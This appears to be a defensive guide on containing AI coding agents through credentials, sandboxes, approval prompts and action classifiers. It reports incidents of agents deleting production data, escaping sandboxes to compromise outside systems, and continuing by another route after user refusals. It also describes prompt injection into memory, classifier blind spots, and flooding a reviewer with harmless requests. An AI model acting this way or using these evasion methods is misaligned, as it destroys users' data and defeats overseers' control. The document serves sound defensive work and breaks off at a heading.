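Rules files are still useful for telling an agent what the team wants, including when to stop and ask. But if the team can't tolerate an action, it needs to make that action impossible, which takes the five steps below.

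### Step 1: list what the task needs

For the failing discount test at the online shop, the agent needs the project folder, the test program and a private test database. It might need to download a package. It doesn't need the customer database, the company's cloud account or the developer's email.

Making this list takes time, and it will often be incomplete because an agent discovers some needs halfway through a task. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can choose its permissions in advance, whereas an agent's task can change with every message. Researchers have tried having a model translate the user's request into a formal policy, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that existing methods usually don't check that translation.

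A practical compromise is to write a few standard profiles, such as one each for reviewing, editing and deploying code. Each can start with narrow permissions and gain more when a legitimate task fails. Someone other than the author should review each profile, since Rashidi found that every enforcement method in his survey assumed an honest policy author and did not address mistakes in the policy.

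A list of systems also won't stop every unwanted action, because an agent can use the access it has to do something nobody asked for. Rashidi cites a study that found harmless but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts.

### Step 2: give the agent its own short-lived credentials

An agent that uses a developer's login can do everything the developer can. If the agent has its own login, the team can restrict it without restricting the developer, cancel its access separately and distinguish its actions from the developer's in the logs. The login should cover only the systems on the list and, where the service allows it, only the necessary actions. For the shop, the agent's account should be able to change tables in the test database but not log in to the live one.

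The credential should also expire soon after the task ends. PocketOS's token was long-lived, so it still worked when the agent came across it during unrelated work. If it had expired an hour after the domain change, the agent could not have used it. Rashidi describes a more ambitious design called PORTICO, which issues a permission for one part of a task and withdraws it as soon as that part is finished.

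Railway offers something similar through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may manage. The agent then works through a fixed set of tools with short-lived tokens, none of which are stored in a file. It can still misuse a tool it's allowed to use, or use an older token left elsewhere on the laptop, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

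This step therefore includes removing those leftovers, which are easy to miss. Dhuri accidentally left API keys for four AI companies where every agent in the experiment could read them, and one agent printed all four while listing its settings. Running the agent under a separate user account or in a container (an isolated environment with its own files) avoids much of this, as long as nobody copies the developer's settings into it.

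The main drawback is the administrative work of creating roles and automating how credentials are issued. A long task may also fail when its credential expires. If a service doesn't offer narrow enough permissions, the team can keep the powerful credential in a small program of its own that accepts only a few requests, such as "add this domain", and let the agent call that program. The team then has the extra work of building and maintaining it.

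### Step 3: separate test from production

PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent working there could find and use a token that gave access to production. Giving two environments different names doesn't separate them if the same credential works in both. Staging needs its own database and logins, preferably in its own cloud account, and no credential available there should work in production.

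With that separation, an agent can guess wrong about which system it is changing and not harm customers. In the shop example, the migration would still run without anyone reading it first, but it could reach only the test copy.

If the agent is confined to a test environment, the team has to pay for a second set of systems and keep it similar enough to production. The team also needs realistic test data, and copying real customer records would create a new privacy risk. Some faults appear only under live traffic or with live data, so the agent can't reproduce them in the test environment. For these, the team could give the agent read access to selected production logs, with personal details removed, and have a person or a fixed deployment process apply the repair to production.

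### Step 4: restrict files and network

A limit on which files an agent can reach must be based on where the files are actually stored, as an incident in September 2026 shows. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a brief based on a TechRadar story, an agent had to rebuild a testing environment while repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. The folders involved contained Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated the junctions as real folders and followed them into the live working files. It deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes and damaged the Git repository so badly that the file history could not be recovered.

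A written instruction to stay in the test folder might not have helped, because the agent was apparently treating the live files as test files. A sandbox that checked where each junction led and blocked changes outside the test folder would have prevented the loss, as would a container with no access to the live files. The damage to Git also shows that version control on the same disk is not a separate backup.

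Sandboxing can also make an agent less tedious to use. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse, in which users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted file access and constantly approving its actions. A sandbox lets users avoid this choice because they don't need to approve actions that can't affect anything outside the permitted area. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of the product. That figure doesn't measure how much harm sandboxing prevented.

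*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the built-in limits of six harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. Each of its 23 coding tasks contained planted misleading material, such as a maintenance document that presented a harmful deletion as a necessary step. Each task ran ten times per setting, with the same model, GLM-5.2, in every harness. Separate programs checked how much of the legitimate work the agent had completed and how many harmful effects had occurred.

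| Limit | Harmful effects, limit off | Harmful effects, limit on | Task checks passed, off | Task checks passed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block network access | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Restrict file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Allow only listed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Block listed commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
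| Restrict external tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |

Each limit was tested on its own tasks and attacks, so the rows don't rank the limits. They show that a limit disrupts legitimate work most when that work needs the same capability as the attack. Blocking the network removed almost all the harmful effects but also stopped agents from downloading packages and using online services. Of the 162 additional task checks that failed, 161 required the network. Most of the tasks that failed in read-only mode required changes, so that mode suits reviewing and analysis better than repair.

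The effect of restricting file locations varied widely between products, which the averages don't show. With the restriction on, the rate of harmful effects fell from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme, an open-source harness. It stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code and fell only from 92.5% to 90% in Qwen Code. Similar-sounding settings can cover different operations, and some still allow the agent to reach the same files another way. A team therefore needs to test the setting in its own harness.

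Blocking listed commands works very well in this benchmark, but Rashidi reports a study of 1,709 real blocklists in which between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. The results probably differ because that study deliberately searched for ways around the lists, while the benchmark's attacks disguised harmful steps as ordinary work. A blocklist may catch many mistakes, but a team shouldn't expect it to stop an attacker. Restricting external tools, as Railway's MCP connection does, left more than half of the harmful effects in place, partly because some permitted tools could still change protected data.

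The benchmark used one model and simulated services, and every task contained an attack, so the comparison between settings is more useful than the percentages themselves, which don't estimate the danger of ordinary work. Zhu and colleagues also examined 40 harnesses and found that about half of the security mechanisms they could confirm were off until the user enabled them. Read-only mode was optional in 30 of the 31 harnesses that had it.

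For most coding tasks, a reasonable starting point is to let the agent write only in the project folder, hide files that contain credentials and block all network destinations except those on an approved list. Installing packages before the agent starts reduces what it needs from the network. The setup takes effort for each kind of project, and agents will sometimes fail because a needed site or file is missing. Isolation can also slow the work, although one design in Rashidi's survey added less than 30% to the time taken by most of the requests its designers tested.

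### Step 5: protect the agent's own settings

These limits offer little protection if the agent can edit them. Many harnesses read permission rules and other settings from files in the project folder, where the agent can also write. An agent might loosen a rule to get past an error, or an attacker could plant text instructing it to do so.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses ChatGPT's desktop app as one example of why tamper resistance matters. The app stored notes about the user in a memory feature. An attacker could plant text in a document or website that added instructions to that memory, making the app send the user's later conversations to the attacker. The instructions outlasted the original document because the app treated its memory as trustworthy. A coding agent's settings carry the same risk, since one edit can affect every later session.

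The team should keep permission rules outside the project folder, under an account that the agent can't use. If the harness requires a settings file inside the project, the sandbox can make that file read-only. The sandbox's own configuration and any script that runs automatically outside the sandbox should also be read-only to the agent. This is less convenient, because the agent can no longer repair its own setup and developers have to add permissions somewhere else.

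Someone else's code can also include settings for the agent. Several harnesses let the user mark a project as untrusted, which limits the instructions and programs they load from it. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, marking projects as untrusted cut harmful effects from 75.8% to 50.4% in four harnesses without reducing the amount of work completed. In a fifth, Gemini CLI, the agent would not start.

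Trust checks can have flaws. Rashidi lists two in Claude Code, both since patched. One could let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project, and the other could leak API keys at the same stage. At the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor without relying on modes that skip permissions. Teams should therefore install harness updates promptly and, for unfamiliar code, run the whole harness inside a container or virtual machine that doesn't depend on the harness's checks.

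### When the isolation is not what people think it is

In the summer of 2026, some of the most serious agent incidents happened in environments their operators believed were isolated. In the Anthropic tests described earlier, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The prompt included a claim that there was no internet access, but this was another written rule that nothing enforced. The claim also gave the models a reason to treat real targets as part of the exercise.

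OpenAI's failure was less obvious because it had blocked direct connections. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses how agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation still got out. Their separate sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages. This service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf, and the agents could also use it to pass information between supposedly separate runs. The agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI had disabled some of the models' safeguards for these runs, but no outside attacker was directing the agents.

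The paper argues that the sandboxes failed because they didn't apply known principles along the whole boundary, not because no sandbox can hold a sufficiently capable model, as some people conclude from such incidents. Its explanation of this incident is convincing, since access meant for fetching packages should not have allowed arbitrary requests. But it doesn't prove that people can find every such gap before a capable agent does, and the paper says that containment is difficult to build and validate when it depends on large, general-purpose services. Teams make exceptions like this package service so that agents can still do work that blocking the network would prevent. A safer exception would be a service that only provides approved packages, can't fetch arbitrary addresses and gives agents nowhere to write data.

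Even a careful operator can be wrong about which limits are active. Dhuri published a detailed plan before running the rules-file experiment but didn't discover until November 12 that the gate had been on in the wrong runs in late October. The mistake was harmless because every target was a mock service. Outsiders also have trouble checking commercial products. In 69 of 130 cases involving closed-source harnesses, Zhu and colleagues could not establish whether a mechanism existed or was on by default. They recommend that harnesses display the settings in force.

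Before starting an agent, a team can test the sandbox from the inside by trying to open a harmless file that should be out of reach, connect to an outside address that isn't on the allowlist, and log in to production with the agent's credential. All three attempts should fail. The team should then check what else can be reached through each service that the sandbox can still access. It can also automate the three attempts to run at the start of every session and block the agent from launching if any of them succeeds. This also catches a setting that someone loosened for an earlier task and forgot to restore.

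## Asking a person to approve actions

A sandbox and narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do, but some tasks need access that could let it do harm. If the online shop wants its agent to change the live orders table, somebody has to decide whether each change should run. Many harnesses ask the user through a permission prompt, which helps only if the user recognises a dangerous command and refuses it. In a test with 1,053 people, about six in seven approved a dangerous command.

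### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic published this test in August 2026. It hired professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also gave the commands to the action classifier from Claude Code's auto mode.

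The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

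A harness that ran only the commands that both the classifier and the person allowed would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), 6 more than the classifier alone (89.0%). This gain is smaller than the testers' overall performance would suggest. They rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too.

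The result depends heavily on how a harness combines the two checks. If a person could overrule every block, and made the same decisions as these testers, only 137 commands would have been stopped. Claude Code partly allows this, because the agent may ask the user to approve a command after it is blocked. A user who knows that a command has just been blocked would probably examine it more carefully than the testers did, but the study didn't test that.

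Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different testers rather than the same tester over time. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest. Fatigue can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm.

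Anthropic was testing its own product and, as with its usage figures, had an interest in the result. Its testers had no stake in the code and didn't know the project, whereas a developer might recognise the name of the company's live database. The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either check would have stopped harmless work. These limits make the 13.6% a poor estimate of how a particular team would do. But the gap between 143 and 937 is large, and a team that relies on prompts would need a reason to think its own developers do much better.

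### A study in which people did better

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a less bleak result from an independent experiment. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

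Several differences could explain why this is so much higher than 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, and most people know what it means for an assistant to read their bank transactions. The session had only 18 prompts, and more than a third deserved a refusal, so participants had regular reminders that refusing was sometimes right. The two studies also counted different things as failures. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but few people would mind. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

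A second group of 44 people saw only the actions that a model had flagged for review. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them. Even a screening model that catches every unrequested action can fail to prevent them, because the reviewer may still approve them.

Yan also tested whether people could settle such questions in advance. A third group of 35 people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, and overall the group blocked only about 40% of them. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the total time spent, including setting the rules, wasn't reliably lower. Yan added participants to this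 group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison somewhat. Even so, an "ask" rule seems to help only if the person answers the prompt carefully.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely and often click through prompts by reflex.

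Inattention is only one possible reason. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and if 97% of the commands are fine, then approving 97% of them is correct. Rejecting a plan is also easy and useful, because the agent hasn't done anything yet and can revise it. Some of the 39% may be requests for a different approach, unrelated to danger. Rejecting a command mid-task, by contrast, interrupts work the user wants finished.

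Developers are also better placed to judge a plan than a single command. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers can see from a plan how the agent has interpreted the task, but a prompt to approve one shell command shows them almost nothing about that.

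The high rejection rate therefore supports asking people to approve plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one. To test that, someone would have to repeat Anthropic's experiment with a harmful step planted in a plan.

### Attention as a limited supply

If a person's attention declines with each prompt, asking them to approve more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation. A program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically and the rest go to a person, so lowering the threshold sends the person more actions.

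The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some number of reviews, the capacity *C*. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches a floor of 20%. After *n* reviews it is:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45, and reaches the floor after 65. If the threshold is high, the program lets some dangerous actions run without asking. If it's low, the reviewer may miss dangerous actions because harmless requests have used up their attention. The safest threshold is somewhere in between.

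Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions that he had labelled by hand, choosing many difficult cases:

| Reviews before attention declines | Share of actions sent to the person at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

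Turan states that this pattern follows from the assumed decline in attention and isn't a finding about real people. The percentages in the table also shouldn't guide anyone's settings, because two-thirds of the 125 actions count as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. A real team would probably do best to ask about a much smaller share.

Anthropic's figures offer some evidence of a decline, though from a far lower starting point than Turan assumed. As a rough illustration based on those figures, suppose a filter forwards 90% of dangerous actions to a person and holds back enough harmless ones to keep that person fresh. If a fresh reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous actions they see, the system stops about 15% of all dangerous actions (0.90 × 0.17). Suppose that without the filter, a tired reviewer sees every action and catches 5% of the dangerous ones. With these numbers, the filter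 helps as long as it forwards more than about 29% of dangerous actions, since 0.29 × 0.17 is roughly 5%.

Filtering triples the protection in this example, but stopping 15% of harmful actions is still very poor. If the filter blocked actions itself instead of asking a person, it would stop 90% of the harmful ones. It would also block harmless actions that a person would have allowed, which is the main drawback of leaving the decision to a model.

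An attacker can also exploit a reviewer's limited attention. Turan simulated someone who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. With a reviewer capacity of 25 and a cautious filter that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. With a filter that sent 26%, the attack didn't work until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. An attacker who has planted instructions in a project could try the same thing by making the agent request many trivial permissions first.

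Filtering also requires someone to decide which actions are risky. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the same 125 actions in each role. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 actions safe, while the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. Real people may differ more or less than this, but a team can't assume its members agree on which actions should require approval.

### What developers say they do

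Long before these experiments, developers had found ways to supervise agents that don't depend on prompts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight:

- setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task;
- working out a plan with the agent and dividing the task into small parts;
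- watching the agent while it works, and stopping it if necessary;
- checking the result afterwards.

The developers put most of their effort into planning and checking the result. They rarely watched an agent work, and when they did, they mostly skimmed. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so these habits may partly be those of one company.

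Some of these developers assumed that the agent had followed the plan they approved. One said he looked only at the plan and the outcome and didn't care what happened in between. But another described an agent forgetting an important technical decision a few hours after making it. Approving a plan is therefore useful only if something later checks whether the agent followed it.

Two larger studies from autumn 2026 asked about permission prompts directly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most also said they checked a request more closely if it was to write, delete or gain higher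 privileges (77%) or if it was unexpected (64%).

These are self-reports, and the experience of Anthropic's testers suggests that careful reading is rarer or less effective than people believe. Looking harder at unexpected requests works when an agent does something odd, but it would not help with the shop's migration, which looks like a normal step.

Wu and colleagues compared how the same developers review their agents' code and approve their agents' actions. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of that half, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers were most likely to approve access to the internet or outside services without close review (36%) and least likely to do so for reading secrets and other sensitive files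 (21%). So a team can't assume that someone who reviews code thoroughly is also checking what agents do to live systems.

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Heavy users may do riskier work in ways the survey didn't measure, or they may rely on other safeguards. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that training people about risks will make them read approval prompts.

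Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes to a file) were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to production settings or access to sensitive data. Diffs may help by giving developers something concrete to look at, or the developers who inspect them may simply be more careful.

Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 survey submissions after removing duplicates, failed attention checks and implausibly fast answers. Their results can't show whether people who didn't study a command were careless or had sensibly decided not to because it was familiar. They also didn't ask which actions people had already allowed in their settings. The survey is therefore better evidence about habits than about how many dangerous actions get through.

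### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users of Claude Code let more actions run automatically than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to an Anthropic study from February 2026. New users let every action run automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions (Resilient Cyber, *The human in the loop illusion*). People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users (The Greek Courier, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, which reproduces part of the study's text).

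Anthropic thinks these numbers show users changing strategy as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Resilient Cyber agrees and calls the shift deliberate. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the change, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since the rate of intervention nearly doubled but rose by only four turns in a hundred.

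The rise doesn't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions. They may give the agent harder tasks, where it makes more mistakes. The users who interrupt may also be different from those who approve everything. And if Wu and colleagues' respondents are typical, most interruptions correct a misunderstanding.

Even attentive monitoring can be too slow for infrastructure. If an agent rewrites the wrong file, the user can interrupt it and restore the earlier version. But at PocketOS, a single call deleted the production volume, and nobody could have read it and reacted in time. Few people will watch a long run to the end either, and Resilient Cyber reports that the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months. Interrupting can therefore replace approval prompts for work that someone can undo, but not for actions that take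 effect immediately and permanently.

### Where to place the decision

The evidence favours asking a person rarely, and only when they have information that the harness lacks. The first such point is before the work begins. A developer can say whether "fix the discount test" was meant to include changing the database, and correcting the plan then takes only a sentence. The agreed plan can also set the agent's permissions for the task, so that departing from it needs a new decision.

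After that, the agent can work without prompts in a sandbox or on a test copy, which saves the person's attention for later. It should stop again before it changes a live system, deletes something that has no separate copy or gains access that the plan didn't include. Developers seem to want this. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. In *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), 11 of 21 surveyed engineers preferred check-ins at key milestones. Neither study measured whether such check-ins prevent harm. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which seems to conflict with its own finding that people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if the person knows the system and answers two prompts a day instead of fifty, but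 Anthropic's study didn't test those conditions.

A team should decide together when an agent must ask for approval. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while the kind of work explained about 2%. Without an agreed rule, the protection of the live database therefore depends mostly on which developer is using the agent.

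A harness could instead learn from each user when to ask. Hedwig, a coding agent built by Shukla and colleagues, asks less often after repeated approvals and more often after refusals. In a small test with invented approval histories, a cautious developer would have wanted to see four of the changes, according to a judging model. Hedwig paused for all four, plus two others, while Claude Code with written rules paused for two of the four. But Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because people also click "allow" when they're tired or in a hurry. A system that learns from those clicks would ask the least attentive people less and less often. Hedwig's fixed rules offer some protection because the harness enforces them regardless of past approvals, and they should cover any irreversible action.

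It also needs to be clear what a refusal covers. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after he refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether that route respected his refusals. Someone who rejects a command that reads the password file may object only to that command, or to any use of the password. The prompt could offer both answers, and the harness could enforce the broader one by withdrawing the agent's access to the login.

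### What to show the person

A typical prompt shows the command. For the shop's migration, that might be a line naming the migration tool but not the database it will change. A more useful prompt would answer the questions on which the decision depends:

| Question | What the prompt could show |
|---|---|
| What did I ask for? | "The discount test is failing. Fix it." |
| What will change? | One new column in the orders table |
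| Where? | The live customer database |
| Was this in the plan? | No, the plan covered code edits and the test database |
| Can I undo it? | Yes, by removing the column; the last separate backup is from 02:00 |

The third and fourth rows would probably be enough for most developers to refuse. Wherever it can, the harness should take these facts from the connection settings, the approved plan and the backup system rather than from the agent's description, because an agent that has misjudged its target will also describe it wrongly. At PocketOS, a prompt based on the agent's description might have shown "staging" and reassured the person reading it.

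Several findings suggest that this kind of prompt could help. Participants in Yan's study saw consequences in plain language and refused far more often than Anthropic's testers, and developers who inspect diffs say they less often approve risky actions without looking closely. Salerno and colleagues found that people already consider whether they can reverse an action, and recommend showing this in the prompt, with stronger warnings when recovery is difficult. None of these studies compared this kind of prompt with an ordinary one for coding agents. Wu and colleagues list as an open question whether previews improve decisions or only make people more confident.

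In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% of respondents said they sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much text. The approval prompt should therefore fit in a few lines, with the full command and the agent's reasoning available to anyone who wants them.

For rare, irreversible actions, a team can have the agent prepare and explain the command, then have someone with the right access run it under their own login. Two of the developers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed already prefer to carry out some deletions or system changes themselves. Running commands by hand is slower, and a person in a hurry could still paste the command without reading it. But the agent never needs a credential that can delete the live database, so it can't delete the database if someone carelessly approves a request.

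## Using a model to screen actions

If people approve most commands without reading them closely, an action classifier could screen the commands instead. Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers. But in an independent test on infrastructure tasks, Claude Code let through 81% of the unsafe actions. The two tests differ mainly in how hard the cases were and which actions reached the classifier.

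### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In auto mode, before running the classifier, Claude Code applies fixed rules that forbid an action or always require a prompt, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Reads, project edits and commands allowed by narrow rules then skip the classifier. Auto mode ignores broad rules, such as one allowing any Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip it too. The classifier checks other shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and tasks that the agent hands to another agent.

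The classifier has two stages. The first answers only yes or no, without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage receives the same text with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so few have to wait for the slower second stage.

Both stages use the same list of more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, using things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review. Under the instructions, anything the agent chooses to do on its own is also unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

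In the design Anthropic first described, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations because a persuasive but wrong one, such as "this target is definitely agent-owned", could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results because they can contain prompt injections. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

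The classifier did worse on a set of real overeager actions when Anthropic included the explanations and results in its input. When Anthropic left out the user's messages as well as the explanations and results, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding results can leave the classifier without information it needs. In the shop example, it would receive the request to fix the discount test, the migration script the agent wrote and the command to run it. It would not receive the contents of the database settings file, so it might be unable to tell whether the migration would change the test database or the live one. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the surroundings, including whether a code repository is public and whether a git command would discard unsaved work. The address of the target database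 would be equally useful.

### What happens after a block

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the decision. It may change the command or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user about each action. If it is running unattended, it stops.

Users can approve some blocked actions, but not those covered by a "hard deny" rule. The default rule covers sending code or secrets outside, and an organisation can add others. To take one of these actions anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

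The classifier can also fail to respond. Claude Code then denies the action, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation. This is safer than allowing the action, but a fault in the checking service can delay harmless work.

### Reviewers in other products

Several other coding tools now have a comparable reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents the one in Codex, and Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe Cursor's. LM Studio's *How Auto Review works in Bionic* covers a fourth product. They differ in which actions they review and how much the reviewing model can find out:

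| Product | What goes to the reviewing model | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most actions other than reads, searches and project edits | The user's messages, tool calls and some facts about the repository |
| Codex | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or use a tool that needs approval | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results; occasional read-only checks |
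| Cursor | Actions that are not on an approved list and can't run in a sandbox | The user's current request and standing instructions; files in the project |
| Bionic | Commands that fixed rules can't establish as safe | A transcript of the session |

Codex relies much more on its sandbox than on its reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

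In OpenAI's tests on invented cases, the Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled it into approving commands. Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. In its announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, Cursor calls the reviewer "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

Giving the reviewer more information can also expose it to an attacker's text. Codex's reviewer might find out from a tool result which database a command will change, but the same result could contain that text. The vendors' figures can't show which design is better, because each company used its own test cases.

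### The published error rates

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for each stage of its classifier. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions the classifier blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous ones it lets through.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
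| False negatives on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| False negatives on 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. With both stages, the classifier would block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions and miss about 2 of the 10 dangerous ones, so only about 8 of its 48 blocks would stop a dangerous action. The first stage alone would probably miss at most one dangerous action, but it would block about 850 harmless ones. The second stage therefore makes auto mode bearable to use, but it lets roughly one more dangerous action through.

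Ten in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true share will vary with the work. The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about 9. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, or between one and three misses in this example.

That interval accounts only for chance variation. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or a later check had flagged it, so the set omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and compare designs, so the published rate could be better than the rate on new cases.

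In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, it treated a request to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction to make it appeared in the user's own message. This is partly intended, because users are supposed to be able to authorise actions. But a developer who pastes a stranger's bug report into a request may be giving any instructions in it the same authority as their own.

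It is hard to judge how well a classifier works from the number of actions it blocks. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective. But mistaken blocks alone could account for that figure. If 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked by mistake, a session with 26 such actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

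### Why an independent test found 81%

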